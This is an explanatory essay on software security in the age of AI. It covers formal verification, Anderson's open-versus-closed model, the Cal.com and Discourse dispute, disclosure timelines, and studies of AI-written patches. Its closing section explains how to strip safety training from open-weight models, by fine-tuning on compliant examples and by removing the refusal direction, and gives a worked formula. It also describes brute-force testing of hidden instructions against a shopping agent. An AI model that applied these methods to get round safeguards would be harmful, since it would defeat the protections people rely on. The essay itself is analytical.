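Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicts that AI will make formal verification common. He argues that proving most programs correct has so far cost more than the bugs it would have prevented, and that this will change if AI makes proofs much cheaper. AI models sometimes invent false steps, but this does little harm in a proof because the checker rejects those steps and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one.

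The amount of AI-written code makes this more urgent. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler. Anthropic's agents wrote it in two weeks for under $20,000, but nobody formally verified it.

Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, emphasises that users no longer have to trust someone's reading of the whole program, because they can check the proof automatically and need to examine only the statement it proves. This helps most when the goal is much simpler than the program. For example, a cryptographic system may need thousands of lines of difficult code to show that another program ran correctly, but its purpose takes one sentence to describe.

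Buterin also hopes that proofs will keep people from having to rely on a few powerful organisations for security once AI models can find most vulnerabilities. He imagines developers thoroughly proving only a small core that protects users' money and data, and surrounding it with less reliable programs that have few permissions.

A journalist who can't read code usually can't read a formal specification either. Buterin admits that one of his examples is barely readable. An AI model could translate the specification into ordinary language, but Kleppmann accepts that the translation might lose subtleties. The journalist could compare translations of the same specification by several companies' models, which is easier than comparing reviews of an entire program.

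Regulators may find proofs useful too. According to seL4 (2026), the committee drafting a European security standard for operating systems has accepted formal verification as one way to reduce risks.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof is only as useful as its specification. If the programmer forgot the third requirement for `larger`, a function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would satisfy the specification. Similarly, a proof that a login program accepts every correct password doesn't rule out a backdoor, so the specification must also require the program to reject everything else.

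Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean and proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is important, but a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Users need other evidence that the program makes files smaller and can handle damaged or malicious files.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this program with an AI agent and more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, which is a strong result for a compression library, but they found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file marked as containing an enormous amount of data could crash it. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

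Buterin gives similar examples. Cryspen's partly verified cryptographic library produced different keys and signatures on certain processors, because the code for those processors lacked a complete proof. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, once generated faulty instructions because its mathematical description of the processor omitted a size limit. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, recommends simple programming languages so that more people can compare such descriptions with reality.

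Even the proofs of seL4 rely on parts of the system they don't cover. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, some assembly code and about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. A processor can also leak secrets while following every instruction correctly. For example, someone may be able to work out an encryption key by measuring small changes in the processor's power use.

Proofs can still catch faults that AI reviewers miss. Category Labs, a blockchain company, reports that trying to prove some of its C++ code correct exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. The company also warns that a proof about a simplified model of a program can miss places where the real code differs from the model.

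### Why there is no such proof for a language model

Nobody has an agreed specification for how a language model should behave. The specification of `larger` takes three lines, but a rule that a chatbot must never help with a crime would need mathematical definitions of "help" and "crime" that work for every possible conversation. Buterin points out more generally that people call software correct when it does what they intended, and that nobody can write down human intentions in full.

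Engineers can prove narrower facts about a model, such as that the program running it performs the arithmetic its weights call for. Such a proof would rule out errors in that program but not a backdoor in the weights, because the specification would define correct output as whatever the weights produce.

Formal verification may be more useful for limiting what a model can do. A company could run an AI agent on seL4 and let it read only one folder. If the proofs' assumptions hold and the company sets the permissions correctly, the agent can't read the other folders, even if its weights contain a backdoor. It could still give harmful advice or misuse the files it is allowed to read.

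## Whether openness helps attackers and whether faults get fixed

An AI reviewer can find the same fault for a user or an attacker, and published source code makes the search easier for both. Public inspection therefore improves security only if defenders find enough faults first and users receive the fixes in time.

### Why open and closed code could be equally secure

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under standard assumptions, opening a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally. He used a model of how testing makes software more reliable, which assumes that the program has many independent faults, testers search for them at random, and developers fix each fault as soon as someone finds it.

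If testers come across fault *i* at a rate of *ε*ᵢ per hour, its chance of surviving *t* hours of testing is e<sup>−*ε*ᵢ*t*</sup>. Adding up all the faults gives the rate at which testers find them after *t* hours:

*E* = Σ *ε*ᵢ e<sup>−*ε*ᵢ*t*</sup> ≈ *K*/*t*.

The constant *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Each fault's term shrinks exponentially, but in a large program some faults are much harder to find than others. After testers remove the faults that take about ten hours to find, those that take a hundred or a thousand hours remain, so the total falls only in proportion to 1/*t*.

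Suppose *K* is 100 and outsiders have tested a program for 10,000 hours. If the code is open, they now find 100/10,000 = 0.01 faults per hour, and an attacker with the same skills needs about 100 hours to find one.

If the code is closed, suppose outsiders are *λ* = 10 times less effective. Their 10,000 hours have achieved only as much as 1,000 hours with the source code, so someone who had the source would now find 100/1,000 = 0.1 faults per hour. But the attacker doesn't have it either and works ten times more slowly, which brings the rate back to 0.01. In general, *λ* cancels out:

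(1/*λ*) × *K*/(*t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*.

The closed program contains more faults. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 effective hours of testing would have removed about 230 more (100 × ln 10). In this model, those extra faults exactly offset the attacker's disadvantage.

### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson used the theorem to identify which departures from its model matter. Some people took the theorem to mean that openness makes no difference in practice, but he rejected that reading.

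Closed code has an advantage when the vendor's own staff do the testing. If they do the 10,000 hours with the source, an attacker without it needs about 1,000 hours to find a fault. Anderson expected this advantage to fade for popular products, because tens of thousands of outside testers would soon do far more work than the staff had. If outsiders added a million hours of testing without the source, equivalent to 100,000 hours with it, the attacker would need about 11,000 hours, compared with 10,100 if the code were open.

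Slow patching favours attackers, especially when the code is open. Source code helps an attacker immediately, but it helps a defender only after someone writes a fix and users install it. If nobody fixed anything, opening the code would only make attackers *λ* times faster. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also have good reason to delay an update that could break a critical system.

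Anderson discusses many other departures, including these:

| Departure from the model | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | Attackers can search open code for it at once, but need longer to test closed products |
| Most faults are in recently added code | An open repository shows attackers where to look |
| Programmers know that strangers will read their code | Open code may have fewer faults from the start, which lowers *K* |
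| A vendor is embarrassed by a fault | Closed code may stay faulty; one vendor spent a nine-month notice period arguing about which department was to blame |

Having many rare faults in a program helps attackers whether or not the code is open. Suppose a program has a million faults, and each takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000, so the chance that these include the one the attacker found is 0.1%.

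### Cal.com's decision to close its code

Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that finding vulnerabilities used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but anyone can now point an AI system at public code. He said staying open was "increasingly like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company still publishes Cal.diy, a version for hobbyists, but has rewritten important parts of its commercial product, including the login code.

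Anderson's model gives this worry some support. Suppose AI suddenly makes everyone who has the source code ten times faster at finding faults. The 10,000 hours of earlier testing are now equal to only 1,000 hours of testing with AI, and an attacker needs ten hours to find a fault instead of 100. Defenders would have to do another 9,000 hours of AI-assisted testing before an attacker again needed 100 hours. If the company closed the code and did all of that testing itself, an attacker who was still ten times slower without the source would need 1,000 hours. Closing the code could therefore help a company that tests its own code thoroughly, as long as AI tools remain much worse at attacking programs without the source.

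Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software for more than 22,000 communities, replied that defenders can run the same tools. One of its monthly releases fixed 50 security issues that Discourse had found in scans with GPT-5.4. An AI agent has to reproduce each suspected fault before a person looks at it. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at the normal price, but about $50 through a subscription that OpenAI subsidises. The year before, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans.

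Cal.com can run the same scans on closed code, so this reply alone doesn't show that it should have stayed open. But it loses help from outsiders by closing the code, and Discourse says hundreds of outside developers have sent it security patches. Pumfleet complained that each AI security product finds different vulnerabilities, which is a reason to want more people scanning the code with different products.

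Discourse also suspects that companies cite security when they really want to hide their code from competitors. It offers no evidence that this was true of Cal.com, and as an open-source company it has its own interest in the dispute.

Cal.com had also published five years of source code before it closed the code, so attackers can still search the old version for faults in any part the company hasn't rewritten.

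### How well AI reads closed binaries

Discourse also replied that AI tools can find vulnerabilities without the source code. A model can suggest replacements for the names and comments that a binary lacks. In the earlier example of the bytes `83 F8 12`, a model might label the number as an age because the program displays "too young" after the comparison with 18.

FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* describes a test on a 1986 program for the Apple IIe home computer. A leading AI model worked out the program's logic from its raw bytes, added labels and comments, and found a subtle bug in how it handled the result of a search. This was one example from a very simple computer, so it shows little about large modern programs.

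The tests by Grabowski and colleagues, in which the best model found about half of the planted backdoors, are better evidence because they used modern network programs. But those programs were open-source, and a model that had seen their source code during training could have had an advantage that it would lack with a closed-source product.

Neither test measures *λ* for AI tools. Researchers could estimate it by giving the same model a program's source code and its binary, then comparing how long it takes to find the same faults in each. Anderson cited an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, but that was long before language models. If AI brings *λ* close to 1, keeping the source secret will offer little protection against attackers. Secrecy will also do less to stop independent researchers from inspecting closed products, although contracts or laws may still prevent them from publishing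 what they find.

The argument about binaries applies less well to Cal.com, because it runs its service on its own servers and attackers don't receive the server's binary. They can still read the part of the program that runs in the browser and study how the server responds to requests, which Discourse argues is already a lot.

### Keeping a fault secret until the fix is ready

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress in software security now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities, rather than how quickly they can find them. Maintainers have fixed only a small share of Project Glasswing's findings, which is consistent with this claim.

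Many projects rely on an embargo, a period in which the finder and the maintainers keep a fault secret while they prepare a fix. This works only if nobody else is likely to find the fault in the meantime. The maintainer Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability that someone had found with a language model, and saw little point in keeping such faults secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree.

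Open-source projects face a particular difficulty because their developers often discuss a fix in public before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a security patch for discussion in August 2026. According to Willison (2026), about ten minutes later a website was receiving related attacks that used disguised file paths to try to reach files outside the folder the site was meant to serve. Such attempts are common, so the timing could have been a coincidence, but Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public repositories.

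*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that AI agents could find the fault from a rough idea of what it involved. When Claude Fable refused to help, Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model.

A closed-source vendor can keep its fix private until it releases the update. Attackers can then compare the old and new binaries to see what changed, but by then users can install the update.

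A serious fault in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites, shows how slow repair can be. The security company Wiz found it with the help of AI on 19 August 2026. Within two days, it confirmed that strangers could use the fault to run commands on websites built with WordPress or Drupal. According to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), Wiz reported the fault on 24 August, but PHP's developers didn't acknowledge the report until 21 September. They released the fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report.

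According to Checkmarx's *PHP2Noise* (2026), PHP's developers had warned users that a fix was coming, but an exploit leaked before the fix was released. Within hours, people were also circulating supposed exploits and fake advice on protecting websites. Users who couldn't judge the code had no easy way to tell which advice was sound.

### Fixes that never reach a release

Even a finished fix may not reach users. Developers usually make changes in a project's main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next major version. They then have to backport security fixes, which means copying them into the versions people already use.

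Suppose the developer of the clinic's booking program fixes a fault in what will become version 5, but forgets to add the fix to version 4.2. The clinic has the latest release but still has the fault. Anyone reading the public repository can see the fix and see that version 4.2 lacks it.

Roi Nisimi of the company Orca Security searched popular open-source projects for security fixes that had not been carried over to older versions. He said in an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), that the results were "in the thousands". The fixes were often easy to spot because their descriptions referred to a security advisory. This is one researcher's account of his own search, and the total doesn't show how many of the faults an attacker could use.

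Nisimi thinks most of these maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Backporting takes manual work because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to focus on new features. Some projects had set up an automatic system that they never used or that didn't work properly.

### How often AI-written patches fail

Maintainers would have much less to do if AI tools could write reliable fixes as easily as they find faults. In August 2026, the security company 1Password tested whether AI tools could write such fixes, in a study called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects").

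The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including Linux and Chrome. Fixing each one required changes in several places. Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the study, explains that they picked vulnerabilities less than two months old so that the models wouldn't have seen the fixes in training (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*).

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the experiment worked as follows:

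1. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine sets of instructions, some of which were wrong about the cause or the right kind of fix.
2. They combined these with three technical set-ups and ran each combination 20 times, which gave 540 patches per vulnerability from each model.
3. They did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for a total of 6,480 patches.
4. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked up the real fix, and graded the other 6,080.

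The detailed breakdown of the failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror*:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed it, but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Didn't fix it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it, but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Didn't fix it and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

When the instructions were correct, 31% of patches were completely successful, compared with 15% when the instructions were wrong. The overall rate of 26% therefore depends partly on how much wrong information the researchers chose to include.

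Some of the successful patches were also fragile. One vulnerability let attackers send instructions to a part of the program that would carry out almost any of them. The models often blocked certain characters in the input, when they should have replaced that part of the program with a restricted version. An attacker might still find another way to reach it. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* reports that only 17% of patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

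The grading was unreliable, though. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that the models graded their own and each other's patches, and that their grades matched human reviewers' only 65.9% of the time. For one Linux vulnerability, 248 patches repeated an error from the kernel developers' first fix, and the graders caught only 24 of them. The missed errors made the models look better than they were, so the critique doesn't show that AI-written patches are safer than the study reported.

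The study also had no human comparison group. In a small pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working without AI produced an effective patch in 7 of 16 attempts (44%) and ran out of time in five. The pilot used different vulnerabilities, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but human attempts often failed too.

An earlier test gave better results. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of AI models and tools on the same 63 crashes from 24 open-source projects. For each crash, the agents received an input that caused it and had up to three attempts, with error messages after each failure. Researchers at Georgia Tech reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combination fixed about 71% of the faults, compared with 52% for a 2025 system on the same test.

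These tasks were easier than those in FLAWED, because the researchers hadn't chosen the faults for their difficulty or given the agents misleading instructions. Even so, about 20% of the best combination's patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some enlarged an area of memory to stop data from overflowing but left the faulty calculation that caused it.

Newer models probably write better patches. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the FLAWED researchers didn't test Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each attempt in the study cost only two or three dollars, including automatic checks, but maintainers would still have to confirm that each patch was right, which that price doesn't cover.

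### Repairing a model after its release

Open-weight models are even harder to repair. Developers can publish a new version and remove the old one from their website, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Releasing a fixed version of an open-weight model does the least good when the fault is that the model will help with something harmful. Someone who wants its help to write malicious software can keep using the old weights, even if everyone else has switched to a safer version. When OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed, by contrast, website owners wanted the fix, and an attacker gained nothing by keeping an old copy of OpenSSL.

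The developer of a closed model can replace the model for every customer at once, filter its answers, or ban someone who misuses it. Zingg and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce an output filter, because users run the model on their own machines and can leave the filter out.

Users can also cheaply remove a model's safety training. One way is to fine-tune it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Another is to find the direction in the model's activations that is linked to refusing, much as a researcher builds a probe, and remove it. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, each list of activations *h* becomes

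*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*,

where *h*·*w* is the probe's score. For example, if *w* is (0.8, 0.6) and *h* is (1, 0.5), the score is 1.1 and *h*′ is (0.12, −0.16). The new score is zero, so later layers no longer receive that signal to refuse.

Attackers can use the weights against other people as well. If a shopping agent runs an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and privately test thousands of hidden instructions for a product page until one works. The agent's owner would want a fix in this case, but the developer may not be able to provide a reliable one.

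A programmer who patches source code can see which lines changed and can often remove the cause of the fault. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights until the model gives better answers to a set of examples. The model may learn to refuse a harmful request in one wording and still comply with another. Zingg and colleagues found that neither safety fine-tuning nor unlearning, which trains a model to forget something, is robust. They also found that a robust fix would probably require retraining the model, which is expensive and which outsiders can attempt only if they also have the data and training code.

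Anderson's model assumes that developers fix every fault as soon as someone finds it, an assumption that fits released AI models poorly. When outsiders discover a new jailbreak, attackers can use it immediately, and defenders may have no lasting fix to install. Openness in AI models is therefore more likely to favour attackers than openness in software.

However, having the weights gives users more control over repairs. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and has tested it carefully. If the model is closed, its developer may withdraw it, or change it in a way that fixes one fault but makes the summaries worse. With an open-weight model and enough computing power, the hospital can keep the version it tested and adopt a repaired one only if it passes the same tests. It can also add its own filters, which work well here because the hospital has no reason to remove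 them.

If the developer loses interest in an old model, someone else can fine-tune it to correct a fault and publish the result. As with any fine-tuned copy, the hospital would then have to trust whoever made it or compare its weights with the original's.
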